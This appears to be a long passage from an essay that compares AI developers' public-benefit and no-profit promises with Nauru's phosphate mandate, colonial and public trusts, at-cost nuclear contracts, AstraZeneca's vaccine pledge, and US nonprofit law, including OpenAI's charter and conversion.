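The phosphate commissioners did not disclose their full accounts to the League or the UN. For years they said that they could not separate Nauru's costs from Ocean Island's. Their general manager later admitted privately that they had been "lucky to get away with this attitude for so long".

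The same arrangement nearly kept Nauru from becoming a trust territory. The UN Charter called for equal treatment of all members' trade in trust territories, which was hard to reconcile with a monopoly. In September 1947 Australian and New Zealand ministers decided they would rather have no trusteeship agreement than put the phosphate at risk. But the General Assembly approved an agreement that November without debating the price of the phosphate.

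The new system eventually helped the Nauruans. Six UN missions visited between 1950 and 1965, and for the first time the islanders could speak on Nauru to someone who worked for neither the Administrator nor the mine. From 1959 their leaders asked for royalties based on what the phosphate was worth rather than on what the commissioners thought Nauruans needed. The commissioners refused to let them have independent economic advice, but the Trusteeship Council pressed for it. Once they had advisers, in 1964, their negotiating position improved quickly. The royalty reached 13 shillings and sixpence a ton in 1965 and 17 shillings and sixpence in 1966.

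In 1967 Nauru agreed to buy the mine's equipment and buildings on the island for A$21 million, although phosphate revenue had already largely paid for them. Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968. The 1919 agreement remained formally in force until February 1987, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade.

### Nauru's case against Australia

The 1967 deal left open who would restore the land. Nauru's leaders had asked the three governments to pay for restoring the land mined before July 1967, each in proportion to what it had gained, and had offered to restore whatever Nauru mined afterwards. A 1966 estimate put the cost of the earlier damage at A$91 million. Australia had for many years preferred to resettle the Nauruans, and it offered them Curtis Island, off Queensland. They turned it down because they would not have governed themselves there.

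Nauru sued Australia in 1989. Australia argued that Nauru had given up its claim in 1967, that the UN had closed the matter by ending the trusteeship, and that the case could not go ahead without Britain and New Zealand. The International Court of Justice rejected these objections in *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992). It found that the Nauruans had never made "a clear and unequivocal waiver", and that records of the 1967 talks showed the governments had expected them to keep pressing the claim. The court excluded a claim about the commissioners' overseas assets because Nauru had raised it too late.

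This ruling decided only that the court could hear the case, not whether Australia had broken its duties as a trustee or whether selling at cost was a breach. The case was still in progress in June 1993 (International Court of Justice, *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru*, order of June 1993), but the two countries settled that August. Australia did not admit liability but agreed to pay A$107 million, with A$57 million as a lump sum and the rest in instalments over 20 years. Britain and New Zealand later contributed A$12 million each.

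The settlement was slightly more than the 1966 estimate of the cost of restoring the land, but the dollar had lost most of its value since then. It was far less than Walker's estimate of the lost earnings. Still, Nauru got far more from a court that could hear its claim than its neighbours on Ocean Island got from a court that looked for an ordinary trust.

### The Banabans and the two meanings of "trust"

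Ocean Island, which its people call Banaba, had the same kind of phosphate and the same commissioners as Nauru. It was a British colony rather than a mandate, so no international body supervised it. According to the law report *Banabans fail*, the mining company's first licence gave it exclusive rights over the island for 21 years from 1901. In 1928 the colonial government passed a law that let it take land for mining if the owners refused to lease, and it did so in 1931. Under the law, officials would hold the royalties "in trust" for the islanders. Most Banabans moved to Rabi, an island in Fiji, after the Second World War.

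The Banabans sued in London. They argued that the Crown was their trustee and had a conflict of interest, because it set their royalty while the British government had a share in a business that wanted cheap phosphate. The case took more than 200 days in court. The Law Reports' *Tito and Others v. Waddell and Others (No. 2)* (1977) lists the questions the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, had to answer, including whether the Crown had broken the rules against a trustee dealing with itself.

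Megarry held that the Crown had not broken the self-dealing rules. They did not apply to it, because it was not a trustee in the relevant sense. He used a distinction from a nineteenth-century case about war booty in India. A trust "in the lower sense" is an ordinary trust, which a court will enforce. A trust "in the higher sense" is a governmental obligation, which may be serious but which a court will not enforce. The word "trust" in a law or official document could mean either, and Megarry thought the Crown's duty to the Banabans was of the higher kind.

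The judge did find that the phosphate commissioners had broken a promise to replant the mined land with trees. But he would not award the cost of replanting, because the Banabans had moved away and he doubted that they would spend the money on it.

Megarry did not think the government had behaved well, and he suggested that it make a voluntary payment. In January 1977 a minister told the UK Parliament that the government had long intended to help the Banabans, subject to the results of the legal actions. The Banabans got a fund of A$10 million, which began in 1981.

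If a judge read OpenAI's promise to humanity in the same way, the promise would create at best a trust in the higher sense. But Megarry's reasoning does not fully apply to a company. He was reluctant to treat a government's ordinary work as a trust because governments often manage property for people without intending to be their trustees. A company has no governmental functions, so a judge would have to ask what it meant by its promise and whether it had set any property aside.

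### South West Africa and who could complain

A mandate was a legal obligation as well as a moral one, because the mandatory had accepted it under a treaty, but it was unclear who could sue to enforce it. South Africa governed South West Africa under a C mandate and introduced apartheid there. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, took South Africa to the International Court of Justice in 1960. They relied on a clause in the mandate that sent disputes between the mandatory and other League members to an international court.

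The court accepted in 1962 that it could hear the case. In 1966 it dismissed the claims without deciding whether South Africa had mistreated the inhabitants. The judges split seven to seven, and the president broke the tie. The majority thought that League members had individual rights under only some parts of a mandate, such as those that protected their missionaries. In its view, South Africa owed its duties regarding the inhabitants to the League as a whole, which no longer existed, so Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in how South Africa carried out the mandate.

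The dissenting judges found this very hard to accept, and so did many governments. The inhabitants could not sue in this court because only states can. If other states could not sue for them either, nobody could take the mandatory to court over its most important duties.

The UN General Assembly responded that October by ending the mandate. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal, then asked the court what the legal consequences were. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the court said that South Africa had to leave and that other states must not treat its rule as lawful. No clause in the mandate allowed anyone to revoke it, but the court reasoned that a party can generally end a treaty if the other party seriously violates it, and that the UN had inherited the League's supervisory role.

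The opinion was advisory, and South Africa stayed for almost two more decades, until Namibia became independent in 1990. The two decisions left enforcement to a political body, which could act without proving that it had been harmed itself but could not easily make the mandatory obey.

### The American public trust doctrine

American law has another kind of public trust, for natural resources. In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including most of Chicago's harbour. It repealed the grant four years later, but the railroad claimed it still owned the land. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the US Supreme Court ruled four to three for the state. Illinois held the lake bed in trust so that the public could sail, trade and fish there. It could grant plots for wharves and docks if this helped the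 public or did no serious harm, but it could not give up control of a whole harbour.

This doctrine limits a government's power to dispose of a public resource, but it does not stop anyone from profiting from the resource. A wharf owner could charge every ship that tied up, and Illinois could charge for the plot. The doctrine would have been of limited use in Nauru, where the governments never sold the deposits.

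Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applied the doctrine to the data economy in *The Public Trust in Data* (2021). He proposed that states and cities hold their residents' personal data in trust and let companies use it only if this benefited the public broadly rather than a few firms. Since developers train and adapt AI systems on data, such a trust could control one of their inputs. But the government would be the trustee, and the developer would be more like the owner of the wharf.

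### How far the comparison with AI holds

Comparisons between AI companies and mandatory powers seem uncommon. The nearest well-known argument is in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), where Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued that technology companies take data from people's lives much as colonial powers took land and minerals. That comparison is about how companies acquire a resource. The mandates are more useful for thinking about a company that already controls something valuable and says it is acting for others.

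AI developers could easily give hidden discounts too. Suppose a developer promises to make no profit, and each task its model performs costs $2 to run. Rival developers charge $10 for similar work. If the developer sells 100 million tasks at cost to a company that its founders own, that company saves $800 million while the developer reports no profit. A government that sponsored a developer could get the same kind of discount for its own industries.

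Selling at cost is much less objectionable if anyone can buy. In Nauru, the buyers and the beneficiaries were different people, so any discount came at the islanders' expense. The beneficiaries of a developer that serves all of humanity are often also its customers, and a low price passes the gain to them. It would still favour those who use the model most. A bank that runs the model all day would gain far more than a farmer without a reliable internet connection.

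In other ways the mandate was a stronger arrangement than anything that binds an AI developer. The Nauruans were a small, identifiable people, with a register of some 1,666 landholdings from the German period and leaders who could negotiate for them. They could say what they wanted, hire an economist and eventually take over the mine, whereas humanity has no council that could do the same.

The Nauruans had an outside supervisor that could demand a report every year, yet they waited more than four decades for a fair price for their phosphate. The supervisors suspected the problem almost from the start, but they lacked the accounts and could not compel anyone to act. A body overseeing an AI developer would need to see its prices, customers and real costs, since the League could have learned very little about Nauru from a statement of profits alone.

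Finally, a mandatory power governed on behalf of the League, so the UN, which had taken over the League's role, could claim the right to end South Africa's mandate. OpenAI gave itself its role, so there is no mandate to revoke, though a government can still restrict what the company does through ordinary law.

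## Public work done at cost: nuclear laboratories and a pandemic vaccine

Selling phosphate at cost did little for the Nauruans, because the governments that set the price were buying for their own farmers. Working at cost looks better when a government hires a private company to do dangerous work and pays its costs but no profit. The United States ran parts of its nuclear weapons programme this way at various times between 1942 and 1993.

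The government usually pays for such work through a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The two sides estimate what the work will cost and agree on a fee. The government then reimburses what the contractor spends, within agreed rules, and pays the fee on top. If the estimate is $100 million and the fee is $5 million, a contractor that spends $130 million receives $135 million. Under a fixed-price contract it would have to cover the extra $30 million itself, so few companies would sign one for work that nobody has done before.

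An older kind of contract paid contractors a percentage of costs, so they earned more by spending more. US law now forbids federal agencies to use it. A fixed fee removes that incentive but gives the contractor little reason to save money.

### DuPont's one-dollar fee

In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, asked the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. DuPont was reluctant because it knew nothing about nuclear physics. By September 1943 scientists had made about four millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, was supposed to produce about a pound a day. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, an agreement between the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago, warned that a reactor could cause a catastrophe if its cooling water stopped for a few seconds.

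DuPont agreed to do the work but refused to profit from it. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its munitions sales in the First World War, and according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, its leaders feared being accused of war profiteering again. The contract legally had to include a fee, so the two sides set it at one dollar. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025), a blog post that reproduces parts of Groves's memoir, reports that DuPont collected the dollar soon after Japan's defeat and that government auditors asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term.

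Besides giving up its fee, DuPont agreed that the government would own any patents from the project, and its president, Walter Carpenter, said the company would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. Without those terms, DuPont could have given up its fee during the war and earned the money back later.

In return, the government paid all the costs and agreed to cover DuPont's losses and liabilities, even those caused by mistakes by the company's employees. Groves explained that insurers could not have taken on the risk, partly because of secrecy and partly because nobody knew how likely an accident was or how much damage it would do.

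DuPont kept its word and left Hanford in 1946, although the Secretary of War pleaded with it to stay. General Electric took over and later became one of the main American manufacturers of power reactors, but it is hard to tell how much its work at Hanford contributed to that. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company agreed on the same terms, again for one dollar.

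Although DuPont's fee was limited to one dollar, the government still owns Hanford's radioactive waste and expects the clean-up to cost the public hundreds of billions of dollars.

### AT&T at Sandia

In May 1949 President Harry Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to run Sandia Laboratory in New Mexico, which turned nuclear devices into usable weapons. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, insisted on taking no profit and no fee. Furman (1988) describes the negotiations in *Contracting in the National Interest*, a history that Sandia published.

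General James McCormack, who negotiated for the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted AT&T to take a fee so that the commission could "make AT&T pay for blunders". AT&T's negotiator, Fred Lack, refused. He argued that a company working without a fee should be free to run the laboratory by "good industrial practices" rather than a detailed list of permitted costs, and he largely got his way. The government reimbursed everything except costs arising from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior officers. A contractor can therefore bargain for less supervision by giving up profit.

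AT&T ran the laboratory through Sandia Corporation, a separate company whose $1,000 of capital was invested in savings bonds. The government owned the buildings, and Sandia paid its bills from a government bank account. Until 1983, the contract also barred AT&T from benefiting from sales to Sandia, except sales of communications equipment. The government decided what happened to inventions, but AT&T received a non-exclusive licence to use them.

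AT&T may have had another reason to help. In January 1949 the Justice Department had sued to break up the company, and Wilson feared that running Sandia would count against it in court. He later wrote that the commission's chairman had hinted that the government would not press the case. The suit continued, but in the 1956 settlement AT&T kept its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which the Justice Department had wanted to split into three companies. Furman thinks AT&T gained little from Sandia except goodwill. That goodwill could have been worth far more than a fee to a company facing a break-up, though nobody can say whether it affected the settlement.

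The arrangement lasted 44 years. AT&T announced in 1992 that it would leave, and the DOE chose Martin Marietta, a defence contractor, to replace it (*To Replace AT&T at Sandia, DOE Picks Martin Marietta*, Physics Today). The annual fee for running Sandia rose from nothing to about $25 million.

### What a higher fee bought at Los Alamos

In 2006, the US government began paying a much higher fee for the management of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The University of California had run it since 1943, and by 2005 received at most $8.7 million a year. After a series of safety and security problems, including one that closed much of the laboratory for seven months, the government invited other bidders. It offered up to $79 million a year to attract better managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Los Alamos Lab Manager to Get Hefty Pay Hike* (2005). A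 for-profit partnership between the university, the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms won the contract.

The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) put the new fee at about $60 million a year. Its committee asked scientists and managers for examples of the fee distorting research decisions and received none. The directors said they still managed in the public interest, as they would be expected to say. But the committee found that the new contracts at Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Livermore, left less money for science, because fees, taxes and pensions had added costs on the order of $100 million a year.

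Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, thought the committee had been too easy on the new managers. In *Weapons labs and the inconvenient truth* (2012), he pointed out that it dismissed complaints about them as anecdotes but relied on anecdotes itself to blame government bureaucracy. He also noted that Livermore's output of peer-reviewed articles fell from 1,400 in 2005 to 800 in 2010. The drop is some evidence that the fee hurt research, but Livermore had also laid off staff, so the fee may have had nothing to do with it.

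Safety is easier to judge. *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report* (2019), by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the partnership missed its safety requirements from 2012 to 2015. Los Alamos had to suspend operations at a nuclear facility for three years. It also packed some radioactive waste badly, which helped to close an underground repository for nearly three years. The government paid the partnership $6.25 million out of a possible $63 million for 2014. POGO, a watchdog group that had asked for a cut of at least half, welcomed the decision in *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*. The partnership also lost the chance to keep the contract until 2026.

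McCormack would have approved of the penalty, but the prospect of it did not prevent the failures. The low fee had not produced good management either. In 1994 GAO reported that unusual clauses in the university's contracts had weakened the government's control and contributed to the loss of property and classified documents. Since 2018 a nonprofit team that includes the university has run Los Alamos for a lower fee, which officials expected to save about $76 million over ten years. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) found that safety was improving but that the new contractor still faced challenges. The effect of the fee cannot be isolated because the three contracts differed in many other ways.

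Several advisers have nevertheless concluded that performance fees do not suit this work. A commission reporting to the Department of Energy (2015) recommended a fixed fee at competitive rates for the national laboratories. An internal panel at the nuclear weapons agency called annual award fees inappropriate for a contractor working in the public interest (NNSA, 2024). The trade journalist Dan Leone reported the panel's concern that the fees could set national security against a contractor's profits. Some people in the industry disagreed. One official told Jacobson (2014) that the government could not "bring the hammer down" on a contractor that was paid however it performed.

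### AstraZeneca's vaccine pledge

In April 2020 the drug company AstraZeneca agreed to make and distribute the University of Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine without profit while the pandemic lasted. Oxford would take no royalties during that time. AstraZeneca also promised to keep the no-profit price permanently for low-income countries.

Unlike DuPont, AstraZeneca had many customers, and no single government paid all its costs. But Samuel Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Who funded the research behind the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine?*, found that governments and charities had supplied at least 97% of the identifiable funding for the underlying research. Many governments also agreed to cover AstraZeneca's liability for any unexpected side effects of the vaccine.

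Under the European Union's contract, the estimated cost of 300 million doses was €870 million, or €2.90 each. The EU paid €336 million of this in advance, which left its member states to pay €1.78 per dose. The European Commission blacked out the cost figures when it published the contract, and the public learned them from leaks.

South Africa paid $5.25 a dose to the Serum Institute of India, which made the vaccine under licence. South African officials said the supplier had justified charging more than rich countries paid by pointing to those countries' investment in research. The Serum Institute's chief executive later acknowledged that his company made some profit even at the much lower price it charged the Indian government. A no-profit promise by one company may therefore do little to protect buyers further down the supply chain.

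AstraZeneca also had considerable control over the end date. Oxford had originally offered cheap licences for pandemic inventions for as long as the World Health Organization (WHO) considered the pandemic to be ongoing, but it gave AstraZeneca an exclusive licence on different terms. In October 2020 the Financial Times reported that, under the company's agreement with a Brazilian manufacturer, the pandemic would be treated as over on 1 July 2021 unless AstraZeneca, "acting in good faith", considered that it was still going on.

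The company did not use the July date to raise its prices. On 12 November 2021 it said it would move gradually to "modest profitability" as new orders came in, and its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the virus was becoming endemic. Two weeks later the WHO named the Omicron variant, which caused a huge new wave of infections. The WHO did not end its global health emergency until May 2023.

AstraZeneca does not seem to have made a large profit from the vaccine. It sold about $3.9 billion worth in 2021, most of it under the no-profit terms, and $1.8 billion in 2022. Pfizer, which had made no such promise, sold almost $37 billion of its vaccine in 2021 alone. Any gain in AstraZeneca's reputation was also mixed, since the EU sued it over late deliveries and several countries restricted the vaccine because of rare blood clots. But the company had kept the right to decide when the no-profit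 terms would end, and a less scrupulous company could have ended them much earlier.

### What counts as cost

"No fee" and "no profit" can mean different things. Under an atomic contract from the early 1950s, published by the CDC, the contractor received a fixed fee of $330,000 a year, which had to cover its head-office overheads as well as its profit. If the government had paid those overheads separately, the contractor could have given up part of the fee without losing any profit.

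The cost of AI development would be even more open to argument. Suppose a government hires a developer to run a model for public services at cost. The developer spends $1 billion a year on staff and electricity and has bought $6 billion of chips. It also spent heavily on research before the contract began. The first year's cost could be either of the following.

| Item | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
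|---|---|---|
| Staff and electricity | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chips | $1 billion (spread over six years) | $2 billion (spread over three years) |
| Return on the money spent on chips | Nothing | $600 million (10%) |
| Share of earlier research | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Total | $2 billion | $4.6 billion |

Neither definition is obviously dishonest. Chips can become obsolete quickly, and someone has to pay for research. But if the chips last six years and the government pays for them in three, the developer gets three years of free computing. It could also charge the same research to several customers. The contract would have to settle in advance how quickly the government pays for chips and how research is charged.

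Staff pay is another problem. A developer that gives its researchers shares has to decide whether to count them at their value when it grants them or their value years later. Either way, the researchers could become rich while the developer reported no profit on the contract.

### An AI developer under government contract

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic made a similar offer a few days later. DuPont's fee was also $1, but DuPont received it on top of all its costs and gave up its patents. OpenAI and Anthropic bore most of the cost themselves and could hope to turn the agencies into paying customers.

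A developer that signed a cost-reimbursement contract would be closer to DuPont. Federal rules specify which costs a contractor can claim, auditors can inspect its books, and the contract would have an end date. US law also allows agencies to indemnify some defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks. An indemnified developer that earned no profit would have no financial reason to cut corners on safety, but it would also have less to lose if it did. An agency that buys a chatbot as an ordinary commercial product has much less control, because it usually pays a set price and does not see the supplier's costs.

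The developer would probably keep its inventions. Since the 1980s, federal contractors have usually been able to own what they invent with public money, and the government gets a licence. DuPont's patent terms would require a special agreement, and a developer might refuse one that covered its main methods.

An AI developer would also find it harder to give up profit. DuPont, AT&T and AstraZeneca all had other large businesses that paid their shareholders while they did the public work. For a company like OpenAI, AI is the whole business, and its investors expect a return on it, even if the company once capped that return.

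Know-how is the hardest part of barring profit. DuPont could not sell plutonium to the public, but an AI developer that found a better training method during a government project could use it a month later in products it sells to millions of people. A no-profit clause in the government contract would not cover that gain, and the gain would be hard to trace if the same researchers worked on both the project and the products.

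The government could instead own the computers and the model and hire the developer only to run them, as it did with AT&T at Sandia. Sandia had its own staff, and by 1987 only 13 of its roughly 8,200 people were affiliated with AT&T. A separate AI laboratory would have to recruit researchers without offering them shares in a fast-growing company, and it could fall behind unless the developer kept giving it the newest methods.

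## Nonprofit developers and the ban on distributing surplus

AT&T took no profit from Sandia, but it still had shareholders to pay from its telephone business. A developer could instead have no shareholders, as OpenAI did when it was founded as a nonprofit corporation in 2015. The nondistribution constraint bars a nonprofit from paying its surplus to those who control it, but does not limit the size of that surplus. A nonprofit can charge high prices, pay its staff well and hold billions of dollars in investments, as some American universities and hospitals do.

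### Why people might trust a nonprofit

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the law professor and economist Henry Hansmann, gives the best-known explanation of why nonprofits exist. One of his examples was CARE, a charity that delivers food to people in poor countries. A donor who pays for a delivery will probably never meet the recipient, so a company could keep the money and send nothing without the donor finding out. Hansmann called this problem "contract failure", meaning that an ordinary contract gives little protection to people who cannot judge what they have paid for. The managers of a nonprofit have less reason to cheat because they cannot pay themselves the money they would save.

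*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early reply to Hansmann, argues that contract-failure theory makes sense for donors but not for customers, who at least receive the service themselves. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare only what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. A nonprofit manager who cuts corners gains less money, but she may also have less to lose, since she owns no shares that would fall in value if she were exposed.

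Hansmann's argument applies better to the safety of an AI model than to its usefulness, because customers can judge usefulness more easily. A programmer soon notices if a model writes bad code, but she can't tell whether the developer spent three months or three days checking whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

### A model of unseen quality

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns this idea into a simple economic model. A founder sells a product, collects payment and only then chooses its quality, which no court can verify. Low quality saves money but hurts the founder's reputation or conscience. If the firm is a nonprofit, she cannot take the surplus as cash. She can spend it on perks such as better offices and longer holidays, but a dollar of perks is worth less to her than a dollar of cash.

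Suppose a founder would give up *b* dollars in cash to avoid each point of missing quality, and values a dollar of perks at *d* dollars in cash, where *d* is less than 1. In a for-profit firm, she improves the product until one more point of quality would cost *b* dollars. In a nonprofit, she continues until it would cost *b/d* dollars, which is more, because the money would otherwise go to perks, which she values less than cash.

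Suppose an AI laboratory sells a model before it finishes testing, and the quality of the testing can range from 0 to 10. Customers would pay $100 million for a perfectly tested model and $10 million less for each point of quality they expect to be missing. Testing to level *q* costs *q*²/2 million dollars. For the founder, the harm to her reputation and conscience from each missing point is as bad as losing $4 million, and she values a dollar of perks at 80 cents.

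| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of testing | 4 | 5 |
| Price | $40 million | $50 million |
| Cost of testing | $8 million | $12.5 million |
| Surplus | $32 million | $37.5 million |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | $32 million | $30 million |
| Cost to her of missing quality | $24 million | $20 million |
| What she is left with | $8 million | $10 million |

Even an entirely selfish founder does better with a nonprofit, because customers correctly expect better testing and pay more for it. But if perfect testing were worth $200 million to customers, she would be left with $108 million from the for-profit firm and only $90 million from the nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. If they are right, the laboratories that people most want to be nonprofits are the least likely to remain so.

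The result also depends on what counts as a perk. An AI researcher may want a bigger computing cluster more than a bigger house, and a nonprofit can buy her the cluster. If she valued it as much as cash, she would test no more carefully than a for-profit founder, and if she valued it more, she would test less carefully.

Nonprofit status reassures customers only if the founder cannot collect their money and then convert the firm to a for-profit to take the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer knew that American hospitals did convert, but they thought the law restricted the use of the proceeds well enough to make the commitment "pretty credible".

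### The American rules on private gain

Most American charities are exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and in return they must follow two rules about private gain. The first forbids private inurement, in which an insider takes some of the charity's earnings. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), which does not itself have the force of law, explains that an insider is anyone who really has control, whatever their title. "Earnings" covers almost any use of the charity's assets, including cheap loans to a director or excessive rent for a building she owns. A deal that the charity's managers arrange to benefit an insider breaks the rule even if the charity makes money from it.

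The second rule, on private benefit, also covers benefits to outsiders, but it allows a benefit that is a small and necessary side effect of charitable work. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), a school that trained political campaign workers lost its case for tax exemption because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans, even though no insider had taken any money.

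An insider can still receive reasonable pay and sell things to the charity at a fair price. This makes American charity law much more lenient than the English no-profit rule.

Whether pay is reasonable depends mostly on what similar work costs elsewhere. According to its *Rebuttable presumption*, the IRS presumes that pay is reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approve it in advance, rely on data about comparable pay and record their reasons in time. The data may include pay at for-profit companies, so a nonprofit laboratory could justify a salary of several million dollars by pointing to what its rivals offer.

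Until 1996 the IRS had little choice but to revoke a charity's exemption or do nothing. Congress then added taxes on "excess benefits", the amount by which an insider receives more than they gave in return. The rates are in the IRS's *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, part of the agency's staff manual. Suppose a charity pays its president $3 million for work worth $2 million:

- She owes 25% of the $1 million excess, or $250,000, and has to return the excess as well.
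- If she does not put it right in time, she owes a further 200%, or $2 million.
- Board members who knowingly approved the payment without a good excuse owe 10%, but the law caps this at $20,000 between them for each transaction.

The cap is tiny compared with the sums an AI laboratory handles, and board members can usually avoid paying even that much by relying on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion, even if the lawyer is an employee of the charity. The IRS can also revoke the charity's tax exemption, but it considers how large the excess was compared with the charity's charitable work, whether it happened repeatedly and whether the charity corrected it before the IRS noticed.

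Congress also taxes very high pay at tax-exempt organisations. According to EY's *Congressional Research Service issues analysis of private inurement, private benefit* (2026), the organisation owes 21% tax on any employee's pay above $1 million a year, even if the pay is reasonable. A nonprofit laboratory that paid a researcher $5 million would owe $840,000. A stricter rule bars private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company, from most direct transactions with insiders, even on terms that favour the foundation.

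### What OpenAI's 2015 certificate binds

OpenAI wrote the tax rules into its certificate of incorporation in December 2015. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry, includes the certificate. The certificate disclaims private gain, makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and bars any part of its income or assets from benefiting "any private person". If OpenAI closed, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to the government.

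The ban on distributing surplus applies to the nonprofit's own property, including donations it has received, its inventions and any shares it holds. The ban does not stop it from paying people for their work or selling an asset at fair value. If the nonprofit owns half of a company, the ban covers its shares but not those of the other owners.

OpenAI's purpose was less permanent than the dedication. In 2015 it was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which OpenAI would "seek to open source" when applicable. By 2020 OpenAI had amended its certificate and replaced this with its present mission. Nobody outside the board could vote on such changes, because the bylaws made the directors OpenAI's only members. The bylaws also allowed deals with insiders on much the same terms as Delaware's rule for companies.

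When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it also told the IRS that it expected to form no joint ventures with for-profit companies and to play no role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said that an organisation may change such plans if it reports the change on its tax returns, which OpenAI had done.

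OpenAI and its critics still disagree about how far the certificate limits its structure. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) argued that an act that clearly threatens the charitable purpose is void, even if disinterested directors approve it. In a letter to California's attorney general a month later, OpenAI presented its changes of structure as ways to pursue the same mission while competing with for-profit rivals. A ban on private gain doesn't settle the disagreement, because a charity that swaps control for shares of equal value is financially no worse off.

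### Lawful ways for value to leave

Paying staff is the simplest way for a nonprofit to benefit insiders despite the ban on distributing surplus. In a 2015 email quoted in the open letter, Altman proposed that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit and that the people building it get "startup-like compensation if it works". The New York Times reported that OpenAI paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. He could probably have earned more elsewhere, so the pay may well have been legally reasonable. Glaeser (2002) argued in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives. He found signs that elite workers had taken control of hospitals, museums, universities and churches, though all four still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete.

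A nonprofit can also own a for-profit company and let outside investors hold shares in it, as OpenAI has done since 2019. The investors' profits are not the charity's earnings, so paying them is not inurement. An insider cannot escape the excess-benefit tax by taking her pay from the company instead, since the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* counts benefits from any entity the charity controls. But the charity can still lose value through the prices the two organisations charge each other. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 describes an agreement requiring the for-profit partnership to reimburse the nonprofit for certain research expenses. If such a company paid too little for its parent's staff or inventions, its investors would gain at the charity's expense, and the accounts might not show it.

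A nonprofit that enters a joint venture with a for-profit company can lose its tax exemption if it gives up control. In 1998 the IRS published its view of two hypothetical charities that had each put a hospital into a company shared with a for-profit partner. Both would receive the same fair share of the profits. The first kept its exemption because it appointed three of the company's five board members and the company's governing documents put charity before profit. The second lost its exemption because it appointed only half the board and the governing documents had no such clause.

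Licences can move even more value. Stanford University owned the patent on PageRank, the search method that Larry Page developed there as a student, and licensed it exclusively to Google in return for shares, which it later sold for $336 million. This was a large return for a university patent but a small fraction of what Google became worth. Nobody did anything wrong, since most of that value came from what Google built later. An AI laboratory that licensed a training method to a start-up would also be unsure what the method was worth. If its researchers left to found a rival instead, they could take much of what they knew without paying for it.

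### Conversion and the price of a charity

A nonprofit's managers cannot turn it into an ordinary company and keep the assets. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out in a letter about OpenAI that California law requires a charity's assets to stay in charitable use permanently. In a conversion, a for-profit company usually takes over the business, and a charity receives money or shares of equal value. If the charity receives less than the business is worth, the new owners keep the difference.

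The conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, shows how much the protection of charitable assets can depend on the regulator. In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for roughly $500 million. At that price the nonprofit's remaining shares were worth about $2 billion. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted and so did not have to set anything aside for charity, because the nonprofit still existed and controlled WellPoint. The state allowed this at first, but after consumer groups and legislators objected, it eventually insisted that the full value go to charitable work. In 1996 two new health foundations received a total of more than $3 billion.

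This was a financial success, partly because the state did not settle for a fixed sum in 1993. But the foundations did not keep control of the insurer. The one that received WellPoint shares had to sell most of them over the next few years and could not vote them freely in the meantime.

Maryland's insurance commissioner blocked a similar deal in 2003. CareFirst, another nonprofit Blue Cross insurer, had agreed to sell itself to WellPoint for about $1.4 billion, and its executives expected large bonuses if it went through. The commissioner found that the price was too low and that the board had not properly looked after the nonprofit's interests.

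Health insurers are much easier to value than AI laboratories because they have steady premiums and many comparable firms. If a laboratory has a 10% chance of becoming worth $5 trillion and will otherwise be worth $100 billion, its expected value is $590 billion. An appraiser who puts the chance at 5% would value it at $345 billion, and no evidence available at the time could show which estimate was right.

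Such values have already changed quickly at OpenAI's nonprofit. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its planned conversion, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about twice as much nineteen months later. A charity can partly avoid this problem by taking shares rather than cash.

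### Whether nonprofits behave differently

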